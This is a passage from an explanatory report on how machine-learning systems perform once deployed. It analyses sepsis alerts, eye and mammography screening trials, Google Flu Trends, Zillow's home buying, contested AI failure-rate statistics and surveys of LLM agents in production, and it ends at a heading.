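The right threshold also depends on what happens to a patient after a rejection or a false alarm. In studies of the English screening programme, human graders looked at every photograph that the software flagged. Retinal Physician describes a test there in which eight products flagged between 23% and 74% of screening visits. An unnecessary flag in that system takes up some of a grader's time, whereas in a Thai clinic under the study's first protocol it could cost a patient a day's wages.

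### Use since the trials

Google has since licensed the model to three companies, Forus Health, AuroLab and Perceptra. Together they aim to provide 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, according to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*. Perceptra is to support about 1 million of these in Thailand (Wang, 2025, *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*). The health ministry has worked with Google on how to introduce the system and whether it is worth the cost.

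*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the model had supported more than a million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia, and that patients can get a result in as little as two minutes. It does not give a rejection rate or the number of patients who were later treated.

*5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, Google's advice to other developers, reflects the Thai experience. It warns that good performance in a controlled setting does not guarantee the same in a clinic, and mentions that introducing AI led clinics to change how they scheduled and educated patients.

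Newer evidence on AI screening in general supports the idea that a quick result helps patients get care. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up as those in the comparison group. Retinal Physician describes a randomized trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening at the point of care completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a standard referral. The AI group could complete the examination without a second trip, but a patient in rural Thailand whose result is positive still has to make one.

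## From an accurate alert to a better outcome

A hospital alert, like a screening result, helps a patient only if someone sees it, believes it and acts on it in time, and the action works.

### Where alerts get lost

Whether anyone sees an alert depends partly on who receives it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) explains why the University of California San Diego (UCSD) sent nurses the alerts from COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis in emergency patients. The alert appears only when someone opens the patient's chart. Nurses open charts often, but an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and could miss the alert.

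Staff who see an alert may not believe it. After many false alarms, people tend to stop responding, which is known as alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model. Ignoring an alert can be reasonable, because at the PPV of 12% measured in Michigan, about seven in eight are false. But a nurse who dismissed every alert would also dismiss the true ones. Version 2 of the model still produces 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours.

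Clinicians can also respond late to an alert. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University prompts clinicians to record an evaluation of each sepsis alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* covers 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, but only 73% within three hours and 53% within one hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

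These losses multiply. TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%, so it would flag 82 of 100 patients with sepsis. If clinicians respond to correct alerts as quickly as to alerts in general, they would evaluate about 60 of the 82 within three hours and 43 within one. At a response rate of 13%, they would respond to alerts for only 11 of the 100. Perfect sensitivity would raise that to 13 at the same response rate, whereas a response rate of 89% would raise it to 73 with the same model.

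Even a prompt response may not help, because the patient may already be on the right treatment. Pressure to act faster can also do harm. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) notes that when a shorter time to antibiotics was proposed as a quality measure for pneumonia, the rush led to misdiagnoses and unnecessary antibiotics.

The way staff receive a prediction may matter as much as the prediction itself. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes two studies of the same model, which predicts nausea after surgery. The software assisted anaesthesiologists with their decisions in the first study and was directive in the second. The results were very different, but the way staff received the predictions may not be the only reason, because one study was a randomized trial and the other a before-and-after comparison.

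### Sepsis systems studied without randomization

In 2022 Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS at five hospitals. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis from the 590,736 patients the system had monitored. Patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays than those whose clinicians did not.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it estimates the value of responding quickly to TREWS rather than of having the system. Papareddy and colleagues note that there was no control group without TREWS. Clinicians may also respond faster on quieter wards, where patients get better care in other ways. The analysis excluded false detections and patients who had received antibiotics before the alert. That makes sense for studying patients whom an alert could help, but it leaves out the burden of all the other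 alerts.

The workflow probably contributed to the high response rate. Clinicians had to enter an evaluation, and at one hospital the developers followed clinicians' advice and made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This would reduce false alarms but give clinicians somewhat less warning. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that TREWS and the Epic model also differ in their data, prediction targets and institutional support.

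The COMPOSER study compared 5,065 septic patients seen at two emergency departments in the 705 days before the system was introduced with 1,152 seen in the 145 days after. Nurses received an average of 235 alerts a month in total, fewer than two per nurse. They answered more than half with "Will Notify MD Immediately" and closed only 5.9% without a response. Alerts were few partly because COMPOSER labels a patient "indeterminate" if the data look too unlike its training data. In earlier work, this reduced false alarms by 75%.

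In-hospital mortality among septic patients was 10.3% before COMPOSER was introduced and 9.5% after, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. Boussina and colleagues report a larger effect of 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) because their statistical model estimated that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. The 1.9-point effect corresponds to 22 lives saved over the five months, and the 0.8-point difference to about nine. More than half of the reported benefit therefore depends on the model's estimate of how much mortality would have risen.

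Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments and tests for 53.4% of patients, up from 48.3%. The share who received antibiotics on time rose only from 82.8% to 84.6%, which seems small for a 17% relative reduction in deaths. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves many poor patients. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses chose to notify a doctor, perhaps partly because nurses did so in the clearest cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

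Introducing a system at different hospitals at different times gives a better comparison, because the hospitals still waiting for it show what would have happened without it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this kind at 19 US hospitals. A model predicted when ward patients were about to deteriorate, and remote nurses reviewed its scores. Among 43,949 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals with the system.

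Taj and colleagues searched for every study comparing care with and without AI advice in live internal medicine, and found nine. The three non-randomized studies, all described above, reported fewer deaths. Only one of the six randomized trials did, and its effect was concentrated in patients the algorithm had classed as high-risk. Part of the difference is that several of the trials were not about mortality. But in non-randomized studies, other changes can also look like an effect of the software. Sepsis mortality tends to fall over time anyway, partly because hospitals diagnose milder cases. Staff also often work more carefully when they know someone is measuring them.

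### A randomized trial of Epic's first model

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) avoided these problems by randomizing patients at MetroHealth's main emergency department in Cleveland. It tested version 1 of the Epic model, which had performed poorly in Michigan.

The hospital first ran the model silently for nine months. At a threshold of 5, it flagged fewer than 12 patients a day. Among patients with a suspected infection, it caught 89.5% of those who later died or spent three days in intensive care, with a specificity of 68.4%. This is an easier task than Michigan's, because doctors already suspected an infection in these patients. The alert came before antibiotics in 53.6% of cases, so in the rest it would have been too late to speed up the first dose.

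A committee of emergency doctors, pharmacists, infection specialists and others then designed the response. They put a simple flag, without the score, on the board that emergency staff already used to track patients, so nobody had to open another program. The software also notified a pharmacist. Before the trial, the hospital standardized its sepsis treatment and trained its staff, which benefited patients in both groups.

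From August to December 2019, staff could see the alert for only some patients, selected by the last digit of their internal ID. For the rest, the software recorded the alert but did not show it. The table gives the results for 598 patients. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if showing the alert had no effect.

| | Alert hidden (313) | Alert shown (285) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
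| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Died within 28 days | 9.9% | 6.0% | 0.077 |
| Returned to hospital or emergency department within 28 days | 30.7% | 24.6% | 0.096 |
| Median length of stay | 4.0 days | 3.2 days | 0.12 |

The number of days alive and out of hospital combines deaths, readmissions and length of stay. All three were better with the alert, but none of the differences was statistically significant alone. The trial is good evidence that the alert gets patients antibiotics sooner, but only suggestive evidence that it reduces deaths (17 with the alert, 31 without). Antibiotic use was about the same in both groups, so the alert doesn't seem to have led to many unnecessary prescriptions.

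The pharmacists may account for much of the improvement. The median time from alert to antibiotic order fell from 1.4 hours to 0.6, and the time from order to first dose fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4. A flag on a board could explain the faster orders, but it is less clear how it would shorten the wait between order and dose. Patients in the alert group got both the flag and the pharmacist, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

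It is also unclear how much the faster antibiotics helped. Tarabichi reports a correlation of −0.18 between time to antibiotics and days alive and out of hospital, so timing accounts for only about 3% of the variation in that outcome (0.18 squared). The extra 1.6 days may have come partly from chance or from other effects of the alert, such as closer attention from staff.

Tarabichi argues that the Michigan study tested the model in isolation, whereas the trial tested whether it helped clinicians. The two results are compatible, because a model that ranks patients poorly across a whole hospital can still be useful in one department, as a signal that brings a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist to the same patient. Other hospitals with version 1 might not get the same benefit, since the trial took place in one department with a carefully designed response. The trial also did not compare the model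 with a simpler alert, which might have worked as well.

### Two generations of mammography software

Breast screening has used such software for longer. The older kind, computer-aided detection, marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. It spread widely in the US, but two large studies, by Fenton and colleagues in 2007 and Lehman and colleagues in 2015, found that it did not improve radiologists' accuracy. A correct mark on a cancer did not help the patient if the radiologist dismissed it along with the false marks.

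The Swedish MASAI trial tested newer software and also changed how radiologists worked. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to maintain double reading because they lack radiologists. In MASAI, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious findings, as the older software had done.

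*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the trial's final results, with a focus on interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between screening rounds, after a screening has found nothing, and some are cancers that the radiologists missed. The trial randomized 105,934 women. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about 11 cancers between two groups of roughly 53,000. The results showed that the new workflow was not meaningfully worse, which was the trial's aim, but they did not show that it was better.

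Other results favoured AI more clearly. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found:

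With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

(The second figure differs slightly from the published one because of rounding.) Most of the increase comes from the additional cancers found at screening. If AI had only reduced interval cancers to 1.55 and screening had still found 5.0 per 1,000, sensitivity would have been 76.3%. This matters because sensitivity also rises when screening finds more cancers that would never have harmed the woman. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers in the two years after screening. The European panel considers finding the additional cancers a real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show whether finding them prevents deaths.

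MASAI's better result may come from better software, the new division of work, or both. But the workload reduction required the new division of work, because software that only adds marks does not reduce the number of readings.

The software has also changed since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which came to light only after screening. A screening programme would benefit from those scores only if radiologists acted on them.

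### How alerts change the record

By altering the labels, staff responses to alerts can make a model look either worse or better than it is.

The first example is a model that predicts a preventable event, such as cardiac arrest. In a group of 100 patients, 20 would have the event if nobody intervened. The model flags 25 patients, including 15 of those 20. Clinicians treat all 25 and prevent 10 of the 15 events. The record contains the other 10 events, five of them in flagged patients, and the 10 patients whose events the clinicians prevented look like false alarms.

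In a hypothetical example, a sepsis model flags 20 of 100 patients. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a culture, antibiotics and worsening organ function. With the alerts hidden, doctors would order a culture and antibiotics for four flagged patients and four unflagged ones, all of whom meet the definition. With the alerts visible, they also order both for another 10 flagged patients as a precaution. Six of those 10 have worsening organ function for another reason, such as dehydration, so they now count as septic. The model is therefore recorded as making six more correct predictions, although these patients had no infection.

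| | Preventable event, no response | Preventable event, staff respond | Sepsis, alerts hidden | Sepsis, alerts visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients recorded as cases | 15 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Other patients recorded as cases | 5 of 75 | 5 of 75 | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| PPV | 60% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% | 50% | 71% |

The model gives every patient the same score whether or not staff respond. It looks much worse in the first example, where responding to its alerts saves lives, and much better in the second, where patients get antibiotics they don't need. A real sepsis alert can have both effects at once, so a stable PPV does not rule out either one.

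Ansari and colleagues demonstrated the first effect in 2025 by simulating additional treatment in a published model's data. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) repeats that result and adds new simulations. As clinicians acted on more alerts and treatment became more effective, the measured AUROC dropped even though the model had not changed. In the new simulations, when alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the PPV by about 65%.

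They also derive a correction:

true PPV = observed PPV − (change in event rate caused by the system) / (share of patients flagged)

In the first example, the system reduced the event rate from 20% to 10% and flagged 25% of patients, so the true PPV is 0.20 − (−0.10 / 0.25) = 0.60, as it should be. The change in the event rate is hard to determine. Hospitals have to estimate it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it, and the estimate is wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways the record does not capture. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit sepsis models that update their scores every 15 minutes.

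Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the second effect may have inflated their results for version 2 of the Epic model. In the model's defence, they note that sepsis rates did not change when version 2 replaced version 1. But version 1 had also been sending alerts, so alerts from both versions could have increased the number of recorded cases by about the same amount.

The same problem could affect the COMPOSER result, because the study counted deaths only among patients who met the definition of sepsis. The published totals work out to about 7.2 septic patients a day in the two departments before COMPOSER and 7.9 after, while deaths among these patients stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. The death rate therefore fell because there were more recorded cases. If the alerts had led doctors to test and treat milder cases, the rate would have fallen even if the alerts saved no one. The increase in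 cases could also be seasonal, since the later period ran from December to April, when emergency departments may be busier. The patients' organ dysfunction and lactate levels were about the same in both periods, which is evidence against an influx of milder cases.

Hiding the alerts for a random share of patients solves both problems, since staff cannot react to an alert they never see. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding alerts becomes ethically difficult once clinicians rely on a system, because the patients without alerts may get worse care. MetroHealth randomized its patients when it introduced the alerts, before the alerts became part of normal care.

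## What surveys of troubled deployments found

Companies outside medicine have had many of the same problems, but they rarely publish evaluations as detailed as those of the sepsis models. Most of the evidence comes from collections of published cases and interviews with engineers.

### Problems at every stage

In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022) reviewed published reports on single projects, reviews of whole industries and papers on lessons learned, nearly all from the previous five years. The sources came from fields as different as banking and space exploration. They sorted the problems by stage: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. They did no interviews. They also did not rank the problems, because how much harm a problem does depends on the business and the team. Their survey can therefore show that problems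 occur at every stage, but not how often.

In data management, finding the data can be the first obstacle. Twitter ran many small services that each did one job, so information about a single user was scattered among them. Some of it existed only in logs, and some had never been stored. The developers of Firebird, which helps Atlanta's fire department choose buildings to inspect, had to combine 12 datasets by matching addresses, and correcting differences in spelling and format took a lot of time.

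In model learning, some teams settled for much simpler models than researchers favour. Airbnb first tried to rank search results with a complex neural network and failed several times to deploy it. The team then cut the network down to a single hidden layer of 32 units, which performed reasonably well and let them build the rest of the system around it. Engineers on Europa Clipper, a NASA spacecraft, had very little computing power for detecting anomalies in instrument data, so they chose simple thresholds or a basic statistical method for all three of their tasks.

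Verification can fail because the test measures the wrong thing. After deploying 150 models, Booking.com found that a better model often brought no gain for the business, partly because models could increase clicks without increasing bookings. A test can also differ too much from the real setting. One team used machine learning to control a radio on the International Space Station and tested it extensively in an emulator on the ground. The software could not handle the harsh conditions in orbit, and the team completed only some of its planned experiments.

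Much of the work in deployment is ordinary software maintenance. Three models at Pinterest used similar numerical summaries of images, and engineers had to make every improvement three times until they built one set for all three models. The developers of an early-intervention system for two US police departments could not use standard monitoring tools, so they wrote their own checks, such as counting how many entries at the top of the model's ranking changed between updates.

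Paleyes and colleagues also describe problems that can affect any stage. For example, most doctors in a study in rural China could not use a diagnostic tool called Brilliant Doctor productively, partly because its designers had not allowed for the clinics' screen sizes or the other software they used. Like the eye screening in Thailand, the tool had to fit into a clinic's existing work.

### Maintenance debt

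*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to explain why models that are easy to build become hard to maintain. Technical debt is software engineers' term for the extra work that working quickly now creates later. Machine learning adds to it because a model's behaviour depends on data that other people control.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" summarises the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a sensor reads 110 whenever the true value is 100. In training, the model learns a weight of 0.5 for this reading, which adds 55 to its score. The team that owns the sensor then fixes it, and the reading adds only 50. The score falls even though the model hasn't changed and its data are more accurate.

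Engineers cause similar trouble when they retrain a model but keep its old alert threshold, since the same score may now mean something different. Improving a model can also break another team's product if that team uses the model's output without telling the model's owners.

Failures also come from the software around the model. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because old experimental code was still in its system. That was a failure of ordinary software, but machine learning teams accumulate such code quickly because they run many experiments.

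Their advice includes continuously comparing the distribution of predictions with that of actual outcomes, and limiting how many actions a system can take before a person investigates. The paper is useful for explaining the mechanisms, but it does not measure how common each kind of debt is.

### Data problems that surface late

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the US and four African countries from May to July 2020. The practitioners worked in fields where errors can hurt people, such as health, farming and road safety. The researchers were looking for data cascades, in which a flaw in the data causes a series of later problems. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

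The most common cause, which 55% of the practitioners reported, was contact with the physical world. Developers trained models on clean data, then deployed them where wind moved the cameras or dust settled on the lenses. In a traffic project in India, a slight movement of a camera could stop the model from detecting violations. One practitioner warned that a drop of oil on an image could make a model mistake blur for cancer. These cascades almost always appeared after deployment, and they took the longest to appear, up to two or three years.

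Cascades can stay hidden for so long because teams usually monitor the accuracy of the whole system and don't measure data quality separately. If the test data are as clean as the training data, accuracy looks fine until the system is deployed.

The second most common cause (43%) was a lack of expertise in the field where the model would be used. One team in India predicted where poachers would strike, but wildlife patrollers told them the locations were wrong. Most poaching attacks were missing from the data. If the patrols had followed the predictions, they might have left other areas unguarded. Practitioners also described conflicting incentives between developers and the people who collected the data (32%), and poor documentation when data passed between organisations (21%).

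These percentages count people who described a problem in an interview about data quality, and the researchers found many of those people through professional networks. The 92% is therefore good evidence that such problems are familiar to practitioners, but it does not measure how many projects had them or how many failed.

### How engineers keep models working

Engineers who run models every day expect them to behave differently after release and organise their work accordingly. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 18 of these engineers, who worked on products from chatbots to self-driving cars.

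Many of the respondents' companies release a model in stages. The model may first run in shadow mode, also called silent testing, and then serve perhaps 1% of users before the company extends it to more. Shadow mode cannot show how people will respond to the model's output, because they don't see it, so it is not a full test of a recommendation system.

The engineers also keep changing their test data. At one company, three people met weekly to review the model's failed predictions, and analysts then collected more examples like them. This makes the tests more like actual use, but it also makes scores hard to compare from month to month.

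Some teams retrain their models every hour to keep up with change, and others every few months. None of the engineers had a scientific method for choosing the interval. One team started a new training run whenever the last one finished, every three to four hours. When a model fails, engineers may go back to an older version or add a rule. For example, developers of a customer-service chatbot blocked any suggested reply that mentioned a time, because the chatbot might invent a shop's opening hours.

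A hospital cannot easily copy all of this. A shopping site can learn within seconds whether someone clicked, and it can try a new version on many users. A small hospital has too few sepsis cases to check a model frequently, and it cannot accept missed cases as part of an experiment.

Problems also change as a company relies more on a model. *A Taxonomy of Software Engineering Challenges for Machine Learning Systems* (Lwakatare, Raj and colleagues, 2019) examined six companies using 12 interviews from 2018. Teams building prototypes struggled to define the task and find suitable data. Once a model had an important function, they struggled with speed, scale and reproducing earlier results. At one company, a model read automatic out-of-office replies to sales emails, and so many arrived on Mondays that the queue grew to almost 24 hours. An accuracy test would not have detected this, since the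 model could read every email correctly and still deliver the answer almost a day late.

When one model's output feeds another, it is hard to tell which caused an error. Lwakatare and colleagues also describe a final stage, in which models retrain and recover from failures with little human help, but none of the six companies had reached it.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness. Its estimates were available almost immediately, while the CDC's official figures typically arrived two weeks late.

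To build the first version of Google Flu Trends, Google compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and looked for the best matches. With so many candidates, some will match by accident. If only one irrelevant term in a million happened to follow the flu season, there would be 50 of them, more than the 45 terms in the model. Google's developers found some of these terms, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter. They removed them by hand, but less obvious ones may have remained.

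Google Flu Trends was partly detecting winter rather than flu, and it missed the 2009 pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season. In September 2009 Google updated the model with data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*).

The new version later erred in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At one point in the 2012–13 season, they were more than double the CDC's figure. Media coverage does not easily explain two years of errors, though it may have prompted healthy people to search for flu.

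Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could lead people to make more flu-related searches, which would raise the model's estimate of illness. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors. One team's improvement to search changed the input to another team's model, which is the kind of dependency that Sculley and colleagues warn about.

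The table compares Google's estimates with a simple alternative to show how much accuracy Google lost. It gives the average error in the estimated percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness.

| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures adjusted for the season | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Google's errors were 56% larger than those of a method that only projected old CDC figures forward. But combining the two methods produced errors a quarter smaller than the CDC method alone, so the searches contained useful information. Google could have corrected much of the problem by regularly recalibrating its model against the CDC figures.

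Even if the model had matched those figures perfectly, it would not have measured influenza itself. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that people with flu-like illness may not be infected with the influenza virus. The model's label was a proxy for influenza, as billing codes were a proxy for sepsis in Epic's first sepsis model.

### Zillow's home buying

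Zillow, a US property website, lost money by acting on its own predictions. From 2018 it made cash offers for homes, based partly on an algorithm's estimate of their value, and aimed to resell them a few months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it told shareholders that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It wrote down their value by $304 million, closed the home-buying business and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff.

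Zillow said that house prices had been much harder to forecast than it had expected. A company that buys a home in summer and sells it in winter needs to predict the winter price. Even if its estimate is accurate on the day of the offer, it can lose money if the market slows, and if it buys homes three times as fast as it sells them, it has more and more money at risk.

There is also a selection effect, which can cause losses even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $300,000. The algorithm values half of them at $315,000 and half at $285,000, so its average error is zero. Owners know their homes well, and 80% of those with the high offer accept, compared with 20% of those with the low one. The company buys 40 homes at $315,000 and 10 at $285,000:

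average price paid = (40 × $315,000 + 10 × $285,000) / 50 = $309,000

The company overpays by $9,000 per home, or 3%, before any renovation or selling costs. A test on all 100 homes would not reveal this loss, because the company buys only the homes whose owners accept its offers. To detect the loss, it would have to measure the error on homes it has already bought.

Zillow's published results do not show how much of the loss came from this effect, from the slowing market or from the decision to buy quickly, so the case is weak evidence about the algorithm's accuracy. It is better evidence that an error rate acceptable for showing homeowners estimates may be too high when a company uses those estimates to buy homes with its own money.

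### Where the headline failure rates come from

Outsiders could study these two failures because someone else published the correct answers or the law required disclosure. Because the CDC released its flu figures every week, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) could compare ten years of estimates with public health records. Zillow had to report its losses to shareholders. A private company that drops a model doesn't have to disclose the failure and has little reason to write a paper about it.

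Published cases are a biased sample, but the bias can go in either direction. Companies hide embarrassing failures, while researchers who ask about "challenges" will mostly hear about problems. Large technology companies are probably overrepresented too, because they employ people who write papers.

Nobody can calculate an overall failure rate from such a sample, but several figures circulate. Shankar and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that 90% of models never reach production, and call the statistic misguided because engineers train many versions and deploy only the best. A team that trains 20 versions and releases one leaves 95% of its models unused, even if the project succeeds.

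A model can be useful without being deployed. One company in the Chalmers study built a model to predict the quality of a paper mill's products. The company had not deployed it at the time of the interviews, but the analysis had shown which measurements indicated quality, and the mill's owners took this into account when they decided to buy a new machine.

People often cite a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail. RAND's researchers took that figure from earlier estimates. They interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. Such interviews can identify causes, like managers misunderstanding what problem the model should solve, but they cannot establish how many projects fail.

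*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from Project NANDA at MIT, stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Its researchers held 52 interviews, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the report as a study of economic viability from business executives' point of view.

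The 95% appears to come from the report's figures for AI tools built for a specific business task. About 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in successful use. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. The 95% includes the 40% that had never considered such a tool, and the figure excludes general-purpose chatbots, which about 40% of organisations had deployed. A failure rate of 75% among pilots would still be high, but it relies on executives' memories and their own idea of a marked effect.

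### Agents in production

Pan and colleagues instead studied agents that had reached real users. From April to November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and 6 with a pilot. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and concentrated on the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so each figure is based only on the people who answered that question.

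| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent takes fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| Team prompts an off-the-shelf model without training it further | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Agent follows a workflow that developers laid out in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
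| Team has no benchmark, meaning a set of test tasks with expected outputs | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another language model judges outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |

The 74% figure shows that human checking is common, but not necessarily that all of these agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", as Pan and colleagues put it. Respondents could choose several methods, and many who chose human checks also used a language model as a judge. With 31 answers, the figure would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random. It was not random, since many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events.

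The typical agent in this study works within narrow limits. One helps clinicians get approval from insurers by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is necessary and identifying risks, always in that order. Another investigates software faults. It can read the live system but not change it, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to do. Fifty-two percent of the agents mainly serve the company's own employees, who can catch mistakes before customers see them.

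Developers told Pan and colleagues that they set these limits to make the agents reliable. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of abandoned agents, so it cannot show that the limits are why the deployed agents succeeded. If abandoned agents had also taken at most ten steps in 68% of cases, the step limit would not distinguish success from failure. The figures also date from 2025, and developers may since have given newer models more freedom.

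### Which of the older problems remain

Collecting training labels has become a much smaller problem. The 14 teams that use off-the-shelf models don't need thousands of labelled examples to start, but they still need correct answers for testing. Two of the teams spent months collecting and labelling data for a test set because their fields had no usable public data. Access to company data also remains difficult. Five teams had to limit what their agent could do, or where they deployed it, because of older software and its security or compliance rules.

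Most teams also no longer pay to train a model or search for the best training settings, since the model's provider does that. Teams still prefer simple designs, and the fixed workflows of today's agents resemble the small network Airbnb retreated to. Sculley and colleagues warned about changes to a model's inputs, but a new difficulty is that the provider can replace the model itself whenever it chooses. Developers adjust their prompts and tests to the behaviour of one version, and a more capable version can break an agent that worked before. One team kept running older models alongside new ones for this reason.

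Teams deploying agents find it as hard as Booking.com did to choose the right measure of success. They often measure how much time an agent saves, because that is easy to count, but it may take much longer to learn whether its work was correct. The insurance agent's developers find out about some errors only when a claim causes a financial loss or a patient's approval comes late. Programming is an exception, since developers can run the code and its tests immediately. Only 39% of the deployed agents in the survey had been compared with existing software or with people doing the work. Google Flu Trends shows the risk of skipping this comparison, because a simple projection of old figures would have done better.

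*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that testing had received the most attention and defining requirements the least. Most evaluations took place under controlled conditions, and there was little evidence from agents in sustained use.

Diagnosing errors was already hard when one model fed another, and it is harder when an agent chooses its own steps. Ge and colleagues describe Claude Research, a system from the AI company Anthropic in which a lead agent assigns searches to several others. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. Its developers could not tell whether the agents had written poor queries, picked bad sources or run into a broken tool. They found the causes only after they began recording each step the agents took.

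Updating the software also caused a problem that prediction models seldom have. A sepsis score takes a moment to calculate, so a hospital can switch versions between scores. But an agent may be halfway through a long task when its software changes, and the new version may not be designed to handle the steps already taken. Anthropic's team ran the old and new versions together and moved users over gradually, so that agents already at work could finish on the version they started with.

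## Controlled trials of people using language models

Many people ask a language model for advice and then decide for themselves what to do. How much the advice helps depends on what they tell the model and what they do with its answer. Testing the model alone doesn't measure either, so researchers have run randomized trials of people using language models, several of them on medical questions.

### Members of the public with three models

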